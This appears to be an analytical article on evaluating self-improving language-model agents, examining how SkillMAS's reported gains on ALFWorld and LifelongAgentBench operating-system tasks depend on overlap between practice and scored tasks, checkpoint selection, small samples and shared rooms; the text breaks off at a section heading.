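# Evaluating self-improving agents on ALFWorld and LifelongAgentBench: what success on unseen tasks and counts of skills can and cannot show

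## ALFWorld, LifelongAgentBench and agents that learn between rounds

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model picks an action, reads the result and picks the next one until a task ends. After a batch of tasks, some agents turn the records of what happened into stored material, often short written procedures, and give it to the model on later tasks. Researchers call such agents self-improving or self-evolving. In most of them, the weights of the language model (the agent's backbone) stay fixed, so any improvement has to come from the stored material and the program around the model.

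Researchers measure this improvement on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an automatic check for success. ALFWorld consists of household chores in simulated rooms, and LifelongAgentBench has tasks with databases, operating systems and knowledge graphs. Researchers typically report that a self-improving agent's success rate, the share of attempts that pass the check, rose from one round of tasks to the next, often along with the number of stored procedures. The rise may well come from better procedures, but it may also come from practice on the same tasks used for scoring, from picking the best of several versions of the agent, or from luck on a small number of tasks. To tell these causes apart, a reader has to know how the benchmarks work and what the researchers used each task for.

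### A vase, a watch and a stored skill

The public dataset *signalbench alfworld* contains recorded ALFWorld attempts, including one at the task "put a vase in safe". The opening text lists everything the agent can walk to in the room: an armchair, four cabinets, five drawers, a dresser, a safe and a long row of shelves. The agent types commands such as "go to shelf 4" and gets a sentence back. At shelf 3 it wastes a turn by asking to go where it already is, and gets only "Nothing happens". Shelves 3, 4 and 5 are empty, but shelf 6 has a vase. The agent then has to pick up the vase, walk to the safe, open it if necessary and put the vase inside. An episode is one such attempt, from the opening text to success or failure.

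*SkillMAS* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that updates its memory between rounds. In each round, the agent attempts a batch of tasks while its memory stays fixed. Afterwards, the system keeps the more informative records, such as repeated failures, near misses and successes that look reusable, and drafts at most one change from each. It can draft a new procedure from a success, but it drafts a repair from a failure only if the analysis finds a single dominant cause, such as a missing precondition or two steps in the wrong order. The system then merges overlapping drafts and uses them to create, rewrite or delete procedures. New procedures stay in a validation pool until later rounds provide enough evidence about their use.

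These procedures are the agent's skills, and together they form its skill library. One skill that Pan and colleagues print, "object_search_strategy", applies whenever the agent must find a specific object or destination. The agent should guess likely places from the kind of object, refer to them by exact names such as "cabinet 5", check open surfaces before opening closed containers, and stop as soon as it finds what it needs. The vase episode comes from a different agent, but a system could write such a skill from that sort of record.

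Another task from the same dataset, set in the same room, is to put a watch in the safe. The recorded agent reasoned that small items are often in drawers and walked to drawer 1, which was closed. An agent that started its next round with the text of the search skill should check the shelves first. Whether this saves time depends on where the watch is.

SkillMAS keeps a tally of how such advice turns out. For each skill and each type of task it stores a value Q, and after every episode in which the skill counts as used it applies the update

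Q ← Q + (R − Q) / (1 + N)

where R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and N is the number of earlier updates. This is a running average: a skill with two successes in three uses has Q = 2/3. A skill that happens to get used in easy episodes will earn a high value whether or not it helped, and Pan and colleagues are explicit that their rule for crediting skills does not identify causes.

The seed system is the agent as its makers wrote it, before it has learned from any tasks. A checkpoint is the agent's saved state after a given round. The active skill count is the number of skills the agent can use at that checkpoint.

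### Learning, selecting and scoring

Suppose an agent attempts the same 50 tasks in each of five rounds and changes its library after every round. Those 50 tasks are its adaptation set, which many papers call the "train" tasks. A rising score on them shows that the agent is getting better at tasks whose outcomes it has already learned from. This might be what the owner wants to know if the agent will do the same chores in the same house every day. But a stored note that the vase is on shelf 6 would also raise the score, and that note would be useless in any other house.

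After five rounds, the makers have five checkpoints and the seed system, and they normally report one of these, usually the best. The tasks whose scores they use to choose it are called the selection set. The chosen version's score on this set can overstate how good it is, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be high partly by luck.

The held-out set contains tasks that the makers used for neither purpose, so it can be used to test whether the reported version does better on tasks it did not learn from. If the checkpoint beats the seed system on these tasks, that is evidence of transfer. Crediting the stored skills in particular also requires a library-off test, in which the same checkpoint attempts the same tasks without its stored material.

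Whether a set of tasks counts as training, validation or test data depends on how the researchers use it. If they use the same 50 tasks to update the library, choose the checkpoint and compute the final score, they have no held-out set, even if the benchmark's documentation calls those tasks a test split.

### ALFWorld's tasks and splits

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) combines TextWorld, an engine for text adventure games, with ALFRED, a dataset of household tasks in a visual 3D simulator. Each task exists both as a rendered scene and as a text game with matching objects and rules. Language-model agents usually play the text game, where a single command such as "heat mug 1 with microwave 1" replaces a series of physical movements. Other commands let the agent go somewhere, take or put down an object, open or close a container, switch on a lamp, clean or cool something,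 examine it, or list what it is carrying. Each game takes place in one room and has a fixed command grammar, as *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) also notes. The main difficulties are therefore finding the object, doing the steps in the right order and not repeating a command that has just failed.

There are six types of task:

| Task type | What the agent must do | Training | Seen | Unseen |
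|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick & Place | Find an object and put it somewhere | 790 | 35 | 24 |
| Examine in Light | Hold an object and switch on a lamp | 308 | 13 | 18 |
| Clean & Place | Wash an object, then put it somewhere | 650 | 27 | 31 |
| Heat & Place | Heat an object, then put it somewhere | 459 | 16 | 23 |
| Cool & Place | Cool an object, then put it somewhere | 533 | 25 | 21 |
| Pick Two & Place | Put two objects of one kind somewhere | 813 | 24 | 17 |
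| All | | 3,553 | 140 | 134 |

The mix of task types differs between the splits. Pick Two & Place makes up 23% of the training tasks but only 13% of the unseen ones, while Examine in Light rises from 9% to 13%. An agent that is weak at one type can therefore score differently on two splits just because the mix differs.

Shridhar and colleagues define a task instance by its task type, object, destination (which they call a "receptacle") and room. The seen split consists of known instances in rooms that also occur in training, but with the objects rearranged. Their example is two blue pencils on a shelf where training had three red pencils in a drawer. The unseen split consists of "new task instances with possibly known object-receptacle pairs", always in rooms that do not occur in training, with different layouts and receptacles.

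In ALFWorld's unseen split, "unseen" refers to the room. The six task types and the commands are the same as in training, and even the combination of mug and coffee table may be familiar. A procedure such as "find it, take it to the microwave, heat it, carry it to the destination" applies without change. Success on this split is evidence that a procedure still works in a different room, but it is no evidence about how the agent would handle a new type of task.

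The label "unseen" also presupposes that the agent learned from the training tasks. An agent with a fixed backbone may instead learn from a few dozen episodes and never use the 3,553 training tasks. If those episodes come from the 134 unseen tasks, the rooms are no longer new to the agent.

Papers differ in how they use these splits and in the time limit they set. *PRISM* (2026) calls the 134 tasks "Val Unseen", whereas *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* evaluates on the 140 seen tasks. Shridhar and colleagues cut episodes off after 50 steps when they trained their own agent, while *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025) allows 30 turns. An agent that searches slowly but thoroughly would complete fewer tasks under the shorter limit, so two ALFWorld scores are comparable only if both the split and the limit match.

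"Val" stands for validation. Researchers use a validation set while they are still making choices, and ALFRED had a separate test set, in other unseen rooms, for the final score. *On the Limits of Evaluating Embodied Agent Model Generalization Using Validation Sets* reports that the best model chosen on ALFRED's unseen validation set underperformed on its unseen test set. ALFWorld's standard splits include no such test set, so anyone who uses the 134 tasks to choose a checkpoint has no standard set left to score it on.

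### How much 134 tasks can show

Pan and colleagues report that SkillMAS solved 126 of the 134 unseen tasks, or 94.0%. How far might this be from the rate the agent would achieve over a very large supply of similar tasks? If p is the observed success rate, n is the number of tasks and each task is an independent draw, the standard error is

SE = sqrt(p(1 − p) / n)

For 126 successes in 134 tasks, p is 0.940 and the standard error is sqrt(0.940 × 0.060 / 134), about 0.020, or two percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in either direction, from 90.0% to 98.0%.

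This simple interval behaves badly near 100%. An agent that solved all 134 tasks would get a standard error of zero, as if a failure on the 135th were impossible. Wilson's interval avoids the problem by asking a slightly different question: for which true rates would the observed result lie within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed from the true rate? With z = 1.96, its two ends are

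[p + z²/2n ± z · sqrt(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 126 successes in 134 tasks, this gives an interval of about 88.7% to 96.9%. The interval extends further below the observed rate of 94.0% than above it because a success rate can't exceed 100%. For 134 successes in 134 tasks, the interval would be 97.2% to 100%.

Each task accounts for 0.75 percentage points of the success rate on this split, so a one-point lead over another agent amounts to one or two tasks. Success rates for individual task types are even coarser because each type has fewer tasks. With only 17 Pick Two & Place tasks, each one changes the rate for that type by almost six points.

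Even the wider interval is probably too narrow, because the tasks share rooms and so are not independent draws. *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) reports that the original dataset has 120 rooms, with 108 in training, 4 in the unseen validation set and 8 in the unseen test set. The ALFWorld paper doesn't give a room count for its 134 unseen tasks, but the file paths in *signalbench alfworld* place such tasks in a folder named "valid_unseen", which matches ALFRED's unseen validation set. The 134 tasks therefore very probably take place in four rooms, with about 33 tasks in each.

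The vase and watch tasks, for example, are both in room 219 and both end at the same safe. An agent that cannot work out how to open the safe will fail both, and the second failure adds almost no information. Other tasks in the split may be even more alike. ALFRED generated three demonstrations for each combination of task type, object, destination and room, so some of the 134 tasks may differ only in where things start.

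Statisticians have a standard correction for clustered data of this kind. If each room has m tasks and the outcomes of two tasks in the same room have correlation ρ, then n tasks carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With m = 33.5 and a modest correlation of 0.05, the 134 tasks are worth about 51. The standard error for a 94% success rate goes from 2.0 to 3.3 points. A correlation of 0.1 brings the figure down to about 32 tasks and the standard error up to 4.2 points. These correlations are made up for illustration, and with only four rooms it would be hard to estimate the real one well. They matter when the claim is about new rooms in general. Someone who only cares about these four rooms can stay with the smaller error.

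The original ALFWorld results offer some evidence that individual rooms matter. Shridhar and colleagues trained a text agent, BUTLER, separately on each task type. On Cool & Place, it solved 60% of the tasks in familiar rooms and 100% in new ones. On Examine in Light, it solved 39% in familiar rooms and 22% in new ones. A plausible explanation for the Cool & Place result is that the new rooms happened to include a convenient kitchen, since unfamiliar surroundings alone are unlikely to make cooling things easier. If only one of the four rooms is a kitchen, all 44 heating and cooling tasks in the unseen split presumably take place there.

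### LifelongAgentBench and its task sequence

ALFWorld predates the current wave of self-improving agents, and its tasks come in no particular order. *LifelongAgentBench* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the agent tasks one at a time in a fixed sequence, so that what it stores from earlier tasks can help on later ones. The benchmark has 500 database tasks, in which the agent queries or edits tables in SQL, 500 operating-system tasks on an Ubuntu command line, and 396 knowledge-graph tasks, which require several linked look-ups in a large network of facts. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure, and the stated aim is to maximise the expected total over the sequence.

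In the operating-system part, the agent gets a goal, such as setting up a directory that a certain group of users can write to, and issues shell commands until it declares itself finished or runs out of turns. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the tasks, and their reference solutions are 9 to 12 commands long. Each task has its own check script, which inspects the machine at the end and returns 0 if its state is correct. The framework then destroys the agent's container (roughly, a disposable virtual machine) and starts a fresh one from the same image, so nothing on the machine carries over to the next task, including any user accounts the agent created. Zheng and colleagues describe their tasks as interdependent, but in this part the tasks depend on each other only in that they need some of the same commands.

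Zheng and colleagues deliberately left out shorter tasks, those with one to eight commands, because replay brought little benefit on them in preliminary tests. Replay means showing the agent records of its own earlier successes. Leaving these tasks out is sensible in a benchmark for comparing memory methods, but the 500 tasks therefore lean towards those where memory has a chance to help. A gain on them probably overstates what the same method would do for shell tasks in general.

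The main text of the paper defines a sequence of tasks, with no split into training and test tasks. This is not a problem in a single pass, because the agent is scored on each task before it stores anything from that task, so every score comes from a task that is new to it. But the average over the pass mixes early tasks, which the agent attempts with an almost empty memory, with late ones. If the success rate rises during the pass, the later tasks may simply have been easier. An agent without memory, run on the same sequence, provides the needed comparison. Zheng and colleagues include one, and found that on operating-system tasks, replay raised the success rate of a small Llama model from 43% to 50% at best.

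Agents that learn in rounds depart from this design because they attempt the same batch of tasks several times. Their developers have to divide the tasks into adaptation and held-out sets, and readers need to know which tasks are in each. Success on repeated attempts at the first hundred tasks is a very different measurement from success on a first attempt at the next hundred, though both are success rates on LifelongAgentBench.

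The benchmark also uses the word "skill" in a different sense from the skills in an agent's library. Its "atomic skills" are labels on tasks. The operating-system part has 29 of them, one for each permitted shell command, such as chmod, grep and useradd. The labels come from the reference solution and exist before any agent has run. Zheng and colleagues use them to measure how closely two tasks are related. If a is the share of the first task's labels that also occur in the second, and b is the share of the second task's labels that also occur in the first, the relatedness is their harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b). For example, a task labelled mkdir, touch, ln and chmod shares two labels with a task labelled mkdir, chmod, groupadd, useradd and chgrp, so a is 2/4, b is 2/5 and the relatedness is 0.44. This is roughly a measure of shared vocabulary, and it doesn't show whether anything the agent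 wrote down after the first task would help with the second.

A skill in an agent's library is one that the agent produced or its makers gave it at the start. On these operating-system tasks, SkillMAS learned a skill for creating symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. Its instructions are to create the parent directories first, then the target file, then the links, and to set permissions on the target rather than on the link. It ends with commands for checking the result. This skill draws on at least three of the benchmark's 29 labels (mkdir, ln and chmod), and a second skill could draw on the same three. An agent with ten skills has therefore not necessarily mastered ten of the labels, and a library that grows from ten skills to twenty may not cover any new commands.

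## SkillMAS on household tasks: what 126 of 134 unseen tasks shows

After five rounds of learning, SkillMAS solved 126 of the 134 tasks in ALFWorld's unseen split, up from 102. Pan and colleagues did not change the backbone's weights, so the 24 additional successes must come from the stored skills, from the way the system divides work between agents, or from chance. Whether they count as success on new tasks depends on where the learning tasks came from, which Pan and colleagues describe in two ways that are hard to reconcile.

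### One round of SkillMAS

The "MAS" in SkillMAS stands for multi-agent system. A manager agent reads the household task and assigns one small step at a time to worker agents, which Pan and colleagues call executors. Each worker has its own prompt and its own share of the skills. In the final version, heating a mug and putting it on a table would go roughly as follows: the search worker walks around until it sees a mug, the manipulation worker picks it up, the appliance worker heats it, and the manipulation worker puts it on the table. The manager passes along exact names such as "mug 1" and keeps track of what the agent is holding.

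After each round, the system first decides which skills to credit. A skill counts as used only if a worker explicitly invoked it, or if the record of the worker's actions matches the skill's conditions and steps. A skill that the system only retrieved and showed to the worker gets no credit. For each used skill, the system then updates Q, the skill's running average of successes on that type of task. If the first four uses of a new skill for lamp tasks end in failure, success, success and success, its Q after each use is 0, 0.50, 0.67 and 0.75.

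Under this rule, a skill with a single lucky success has a value of 1 and outranks a skill with nine successes in ten, although the validation pool for new skills should catch some of these cases. Step matching also does too little to penalize skills that merely describe what success looks like. Nearly every successful heating episode consists of finding, taking, heating and placing an object, so a skill that lists those steps can match a success even if the worker ignored its text. If the worker never finds the object, the record may not match the skill, and then the failure doesn't count against it, so the values of such skills would drift towards 1.

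The system also keeps a value for each worker and updates it in the same way, using the result of the whole episode for every worker that took part. If the search worker finds the mug and the appliance worker then fails to heat it, both workers' values go down.

The system next edits the library. It can correct a skill's preconditions or the order of its steps, narrow the situations in which it retrieves the skill, or split the skill in two. If failures persist after these repairs, or accumulate in a worker whose skills interfere with each other, the system can add a specialist, merge or remove workers, or change the boundaries between them. It makes at most one such change per round, and only if the failures and the workers' values meet rules that Pan and colleagues fixed separately for each benchmark.

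For ALFWorld, these rules include a vocabulary for the phases of a task: search, manipulation, appliance use and a general category. The three specialists SkillMAS later added were workers for search, manipulation and appliance use. The system may have decided when to add each one, but its makers had largely supplied the division of labour.

### Where the 24 extra tasks came from

Pan and colleagues ran the same 70 tasks in every round:

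| Round | Solved, of 70 | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 (77.1%) | seed workers |
| 1 | 61 (87.1%) | search worker added |
| 2 | 62 (88.6%) | manipulation worker added |
| 3 | 63 (90.0%) | appliance worker added |
| 4 | 62 (88.6%) | no change |
| 5 | 66 (94.3%) | no change |

Seven of the twelve additional tasks solved came with the first update. That update added a search worker and also enlarged the library, so we can't tell from the table which of the two helped. The next three rounds are effectively flat, since a difference of one task could easily come from randomness in the model's answers. The gain of four tasks in round 5 is larger, but Pan and colleagues picked that round because it scored highest.

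They then ran the round-5 checkpoint on all 134 tasks and compared it with the seed system:

| Task type | Tasks according to ALFWorld | Tasks according to SkillMAS | Seed system | Round 5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examine in Light | 18 | 18 | 5 | 17 | +12 |
| Pick & Place | 24 | 34 | 28 | 33 | +5 |
| Clean & Place | 31 | 31 | 27 | 28 | +1 |
| Heat & Place | 23 | 13 | 11 | 12 | +1 |
| Cool & Place | 21 | 21 | 18 | 20 | +2 |
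| Pick Two & Place | 17 | 17 | 13 | 16 | +3 |
| All | 134 | 134 | 102 | 126 | +24 |

Half of the net gain comes from the "examine" tasks, which make up 13% of the split. The seed system solved 28% of them, compared with 84% of the other tasks.

A walkthrough published by Shridhar and colleagues suggests why. The task is to "examine the alarmclock with the desklamp". The player picks up the alarm clock, walks to the side table with the lamp, and types "use desklamp 1", which completes the task. But ALFWorld also has an "examine" command, which only returns a description, so an agent that takes the goal literally and types "examine alarmclock 2" is no closer to finishing. The knowledge needed to avoid this mistake fits in one line, and the appliance skill in SkillMAS's final library has such a line, which treats examining as switching on a lamp while holding the object.

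Learning the lamp rule is a real improvement, and the rule should work in any ALFWorld room. But the size of the gain depends heavily on what the makers left out of the seed system. If the makers had included the lamp rule and the seed system had solved the same 17 examine tasks, it would have started at 114 solved tasks. Learning would then have added 12 tasks, or 9 percentage points instead of 18.

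In the table, Pan and colleagues also count 34 Pick & Place tasks and 13 Heat & Place tasks, where Shridhar and colleagues list 24 and 23. The counts for the other four types match, so ten heating tasks are probably in the wrong row. ALFWorld phrases half of its heating goals as "heat some mug and put it in…" and the other half as "put a hot mug in…". One guess is that a program sorted the tasks by looking for the word "heat", which would miss the second phrasing and might file those tasks under Pick & Place. That would explain why only heating tasks seem to be misplaced, since "clean" and "cool" appear in both phrasings of their goals.

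The error doesn't affect the totals, but it makes the two rows unreliable on their own. It is safer to combine them, which gives a rise from 39 to 45 out of 47. The error could also have affected the learning. SkillMAS keeps a separate value for each skill and task type, so if it used the same labels internally, experience from "put a hot mug" tasks went into the values for plain Pick & Place.

### Were the 134 tasks held out?

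Pan and colleagues write in the main text that they sampled the 70 adaptation tasks from "the 134-task evolution pool" and reserved the full unseen split for evaluating selected checkpoints. In an appendix paragraph about the ALFWorld unseen domain, they write that the 70 tasks came from "the 134-task set". The revised version of 16 May 2026 contains both wordings.

The evolution pool may consist of 134 different tasks, perhaps from ALFWorld's 3,553 training tasks. Pan and colleagues call the 70 tasks a "train subset" and describe the final result as a transfer to the full unseen split, which suggests this reading. If so, all 134 scored tasks were held out, because the agent learned from other tasks and its makers used other tasks to choose the checkpoint.

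The 70 tasks may instead be part of the 134. The agent would then have already attempted more than half of the tasks behind the headline score in earlier rounds, and its scores on them would have determined which checkpoint was reported.

The nested reading seems more likely. ALFWorld has no standard pool of 134 tasks apart from the unseen split, and a second pool of exactly that size would be a strange coincidence. The round-by-round results are also labeled "ALFWorld unseen domain". "Reserved" could mean that only selected checkpoints ran on the full set. On τ-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, Pan and colleagues openly report a headline score on 114 tasks that include the 74 used for adaptation. A list of the 70 task files would settle the question, because the file paths identify the split.

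Suppose the tasks are nested, and suppose each checkpoint got the same results on the 70 tasks in the full evaluation as in its own round. Subtraction then gives the results on the other 64:

| Tasks | Seed system | Round 5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 adaptation tasks | 54 (77.1%) | 66 (94.3%) | +12 |
| Other 64 tasks | 48 (75.0%) | 60 (93.8%) | +12 |
| All 134 tasks | 102 (76.1%) | 126 (94.0%) | +24 |

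The agent gained as much on the 64 tasks it had never attempted as on its practice tasks. This makes the overlap less of a concern, because if SkillMAS had mainly stored answers to particular tasks, the gain on those 64 should have been smaller.

The assumption about matching results is probably not exactly right, since a language model can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. But part of the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Even if the round-5 checkpoint solved all 70 adaptation tasks in the full evaluation, it must have solved at least 56 of the other 64, or 87.5%, which is well above the seed system's overall 76.1%.

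On the nested reading, the agent practised on 70 of the 134 tasks. All 134 very probably share four rooms, so the agent had almost certainly been in every room where the other 64 take place. It could have learned which kitchen cabinet holds the mugs, for example, which would help on both groups of tasks. The skills that Pan and colleagues print contain general advice and no room-specific hints, but these are only a selection. On this reading, the 64 tasks are evidence of transfer to new tasks in familiar rooms, which is less than "unseen" suggests.

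In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) distinguish agents that learn on one set of tasks and are tested on another from agents whose evaluation mixes the two. They place an earlier system, RAP, in the mixed group because it makes several passes over the same dataset, and they argue that such a test does not measure true generalisation. If the 70 tasks are among the 134, SkillMAS's 94.0% also belongs in the mixed group, but the estimated 60 of 64 would not.

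### Could the gain be luck?

The seed system and the round-5 checkpoint attempted the same 134 tasks, so it is natural to compare them task by task. Some tasks went from failure to success, and others may have gone from success to failure. Call the numbers of these tasks b and c. Pan and colleagues report only totals, but those totals limit what b and c can be.

The seed system failed 32 tasks and the round-5 checkpoint failed 8, so the number of tasks fixed (b) must exceed the number broken (c) by 24. The possibilities range from 24 tasks fixed and none broken to 32 fixed and 8 broken.

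McNemar's test, the usual test for paired results like these, uses only the tasks on which the two versions differ. If the versions were equally good, each would be as likely as the other to succeed on any one of those tasks. In the least favourable case for SkillMAS, the split is 32 to 8. The probability of a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would be about 0.0002 if the versions were equally good. In this worst case, an approximate 95% interval for the gain is 9 to 27 percentage points.

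The gain also doesn't come entirely from the examine tasks. Without them, the score still rises from 97 to 109 of 116. The worst case is 19 tasks fixed and 7 broken, with a probability of about 0.03. That is weaker evidence, though leaving out the task type with the largest gain is a harsh test. For the 64 tasks under the nested reading, the worst case is 16 fixed and 4 broken, with a probability of about 0.01.

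So the rise from 102 to 126 is larger than one would expect from luck when each version is run once. But this calculation treats the tasks as independent, and they aren't. If a dozen examine tasks all failed because the seed system didn't use the lamp correctly, a single discovery fixed all twelve. Tasks also share rooms, which matters at least for claims about rooms in general. In the worst case, the 24-task gain is 3.8 standard errors from zero if tasks are independent. As an illustration, a correlation of 0.05 between the gains on tasks in the same room would reduce this to about 2.3, and a correlation of 0.1 would reduce it to about 1.8, just below the conventional threshold of 1.96.

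Learning also involves luck. Restarting SkillMAS from the seed system would produce different episodes, different skills and perhaps a different score. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not repeat runs with several random seeds or perform formal significance tests. Sarukkai and colleagues repeated their learning process five times and saw early differences in what an agent stored grow into sizeable differences in performance later. Still, the spread they report for their best method on ALFWorld is about three percentage points. If SkillMAS varies by a similar amount, luck in learning would not explain an 18-point gain.

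### The one-point lead over a published 93.0%

Pan and colleagues compare SkillMAS's 94.0% with the published 93.0% for Traj-Bootstrap, a method by Sarukkai and colleagues. Traj-Bootstrap stores complete records of successful episodes and shows the agent the most similar ones at each step. On 134 tasks, 93.0% is 124.6 successes, so SkillMAS leads by less than two tasks. The interval for SkillMAS's score, 88.7% to 96.9%, includes 93.0%.

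Traj-Bootstrap's 93.0% is an average over five runs, reported as 0.93 ± 0.03, whereas SkillMAS's score comes from one selected checkpoint. If the ± 0.03 is a standard deviation between runs, more than a third of Traj-Bootstrap's individual runs should score above SkillMAS's 94.0%. Pan and colleagues label the 93.0% as a reference and say that their table is not a protocol-matched leaderboard.

The amount of training is a more interesting difference. The version of Traj-Bootstrap that scored 93.0% learned from about 3,500 tasks, kept five databases in parallel and filtered the stored episodes in two ways. Plain Traj-Bootstrap scored 89% with the same tasks. With only 100 training tasks, the best version scored 86%. Sarukkai and colleagues kept the training tasks separate from the 134 test tasks.

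SkillMAS attempted 70 tasks repeatedly, and it is unclear whether they were separate from the test set. If they were, reaching 94% from so few tasks would be notable, and much more impressive than a one-point lead. If they were part of the test set, comparing that result with Traj-Bootstrap's 86% is unfair to Traj-Bootstrap. This ambiguity matters more for the comparison than for whether SkillMAS learned anything.

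The models may differ as well. Pan and colleagues write that they used GPT-4o-mini "wherever possible", so they may have used a stronger model in some role. That could raise the success rate considerably. Sarukkai and colleagues report that AutoManual, an agent that writes its own instruction manual from 36 training tasks, solved 72% of the test tasks with GPT-4o-mini alone and 91% when the larger GPT-4-turbo did part of the work.

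Pan and colleagues also do not fully report tokens, running time or cost, and they list this among the paper's limitations. A manager with several workers may well need more model calls per task than a single agent, and extra calls can raise the success rate without any learning. In Sarukkai and colleagues' tests, an agent with a fixed set of examples solved 73% of the tasks on one attempt, and 94% when it had four attempts and needed only one success. Few users have a reliable automatic check for which of four attempts worked, so repeated attempts are no substitute for SkillMAS. But the difference shows how much a success rate can depend on the number of attempts, which makes it hard to interpret without a report of the resources used per task.

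### What the makers supplied at the start

The lowest scores in Pan and colleagues' comparison come from *ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025), which tested several ways of prompting a model on ALFWorld. GPT-4o-mini solved 43.3% of the tasks when it chose actions without writing any reasoning, and 53.0% with ReAct, a common method in which the model writes a short thought before each action.

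SkillMAS had much of its lead over these figures before it learned from any tasks. Its seed system solved 76.1%, and its final checkpoint solved 94.0%. Of the 41 points between ReAct and the final checkpoint, the seed system had 23, and the other 18 came during the learning rounds. This split is rough because the scores come from different test programs and prompts. Sarukkai and colleagues had a similar starting point, with GPT-4o-mini solving 73% when given 18 example episodes supplied by people. Good preparation by humans can evidently raise this model's score considerably on ALFWorld.

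SkillMAS had five seed skills before round 0. One of them, "task_decomposition", is a set of instructions for the manager. The manager should first identify whether the task is to place, clean, heat, cool or examine something. It should then call the search worker if the object's location is unknown, and involve an appliance only once the exact object and appliance are known. These instructions are a decent summary of how to play ALFWorld.

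It is harder to tell exactly which skills the system added. Pan and colleagues name 13 skills across the final workers and their examples, matching the number of active skills in round 5. Four have names that mark them as learned, such as "pick_heat_then_place_learned_r5". The other nine have names like "alfworld/examine_procedure". Since the seed system had only five skills, at least four of these nine must have been added later, but the names don't show which.

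This matters most for the examine tasks. If "examine_procedure" was a seed skill, the seed system had it and still solved only 5 of 18 examine tasks, so the improvement must have come from something else, such as the new search worker or a better description of the lamp rule. If the system wrote the skill after round 0, the skill is the obvious candidate to explain the largest gain in the table.

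Even the skills that SkillMAS wrote itself draw on more than its experience. When it drafts or repairs a skill, it first looks up a few "policy cards" from a fixed index of seed skills, previously validated skills and expert examples for the benchmark. Pan and colleagues describe the cards as guidance for repairs rather than as a general planner. But some of the content of a skill written with an expert example at hand may come from the expert, and measuring how much would require an experiment without the cards.

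Pan and colleagues say they did not isolate what each part of SkillMAS contributes. They also caution that the gains depend on the particular prompts, models, test programs and ways of choosing a checkpoint. They did swap parts between the seed and final systems, and the final library combined with the seed workers scored below the seed system. But all four versions in that experiment had a skill library, so it did not test how the system performs without one.

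## SkillMAS on operating-system tasks: 78% on one hundred tasks, 63% on the next

On the operating-system tasks of LifelongAgentBench, SkillMAS improved from 62 to 78 solved tasks out of 100 while practising on those same tasks. The selected checkpoint then solved 63 of the next hundred. Pan and colleagues mention this second result in half a sentence of an appendix, although it is the only score in their paper that clearly comes from tasks outside the practice set. They don't report the seed system's score on the second hundred, so the improvement may have almost disappeared on new tasks, or it may have survived in part or in full.

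### Five rounds on the same hundred tasks

| Round | Solved, of 100 | Active skills | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | 4 | seed workers |
| 1 | 65 | 7 | no change |
| 2 | 75 | 9 | worker for users, groups and permissions added |
| 3 | 78 | 10 | worker for text and logs added |
| 4 | 75 | 10 | no change |

Pan and colleagues picked the hundred tasks once and reused them in every round. They chose their own split between training and evaluation tasks because LifelongAgentBench has no training split, as Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) also note in *LifeMem*.

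As on ALFWorld, the largest gain came with both new skills and a new worker. Here the gain was ten tasks, in round 2. Scores show no clear trend after that, and the last three rounds average 76. Pan and colleagues again selected the highest-scoring round, round 3.

The gain of 16 tasks is also less certain than the gain on ALFWorld. In the least favourable case, round 3 fixed 38 tasks and broke 22, which gives a p-value of about 0.05 on McNemar's test. In the most favourable case, it fixed 16 and broke none, which is very unlikely to be due to luck.

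For the headline result, Pan and colleagues report the best checkpoint's score on 150 tasks. They call this the "full" evaluation set, although the benchmark has 500 operating-system tasks. Unlike on ALFWorld, they ran the competing methods themselves:

| Method | Solved, of 150 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 89 | 59.3% |
| ReAct | 93 | 62.0% |
| CDMem | 102 | 68.0% |
| Traj-Bootstrap | 105 | 70.0% |
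| SkillMAS | 115 | 76.7% |

CDMem is another method that gives the agent material from past episodes. SkillMAS solved ten more tasks than Traj-Bootstrap. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.002 if SkillMAS solved everything Traj-Bootstrap solved plus those ten, and about 0.3 if the two methods failed on entirely different tasks. The totals are consistent with both cases, and we would need results for each task to distinguish them. Pan and colleagues also don't say which tasks CDMem and Traj-Bootstrap learned from. Traj-Bootstrap would be a weak competitor if it had few stored episodes.

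The lead over ReAct is 22 tasks, which is hard to attribute to chance even in the least favourable case (a probability of about 0.03). On ALFWorld, the seed system was 23 points ahead of ReAct before it learned anything. On the operating-system tasks, the seed system solved 62 of its 100 tasks, and ReAct solved 62.0% of the 150. If the two sets are about equally hard, SkillMAS started with no advantage, and its lead came from the learning rounds. But Pan and colleagues don't report the seed system's score on the 150 tasks either, so this inference relies on scores from two different sets.

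### A skill for counting log lines

One of the ten skills covers tasks where the worker must count the lines in all the .log files in a directory and write the total to a file. The obvious command is "wc -l" followed by the file names. For two files with 12 and 30 lines, it prints 12, 30, and then the total, 42, so a script that adds up the rows gets 84. The skill's instruction is to join the files first and count once, with "cat /var/log/app/*.log | wc -l", which prints only 42. If there are no log files, the worker should write 0.

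This advice is sound and should work on any task of this kind once the worker changes the directory, but it is narrow. Another printed skill covers creating a group, adding users and setting up a directory that the group owns. Ten skills of this size might cover a good part of the hundred tasks they came from and much less of the next hundred. Pan and colleagues report that the repair behind the log-counting skill passed the benchmark's check on its source episode at the first attempt. This confirms that the repair fixes the original failure, but only on the task the skill came from.

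The skill's name begins with "case_r3_ep_29", which suggests that it came from episode 29 of round 3. SkillMAS keeps its library fixed during a round, so a skill written from that episode could not have contributed to the 78 successes in round 3. Yet Pan and colleagues list it as part of the round-3 checkpoint, perhaps because they saved the checkpoint after that round's update. If so, the version they tried on the next hundred tasks was the one that scored 75 in round 4.

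### What the drop to 63 can show

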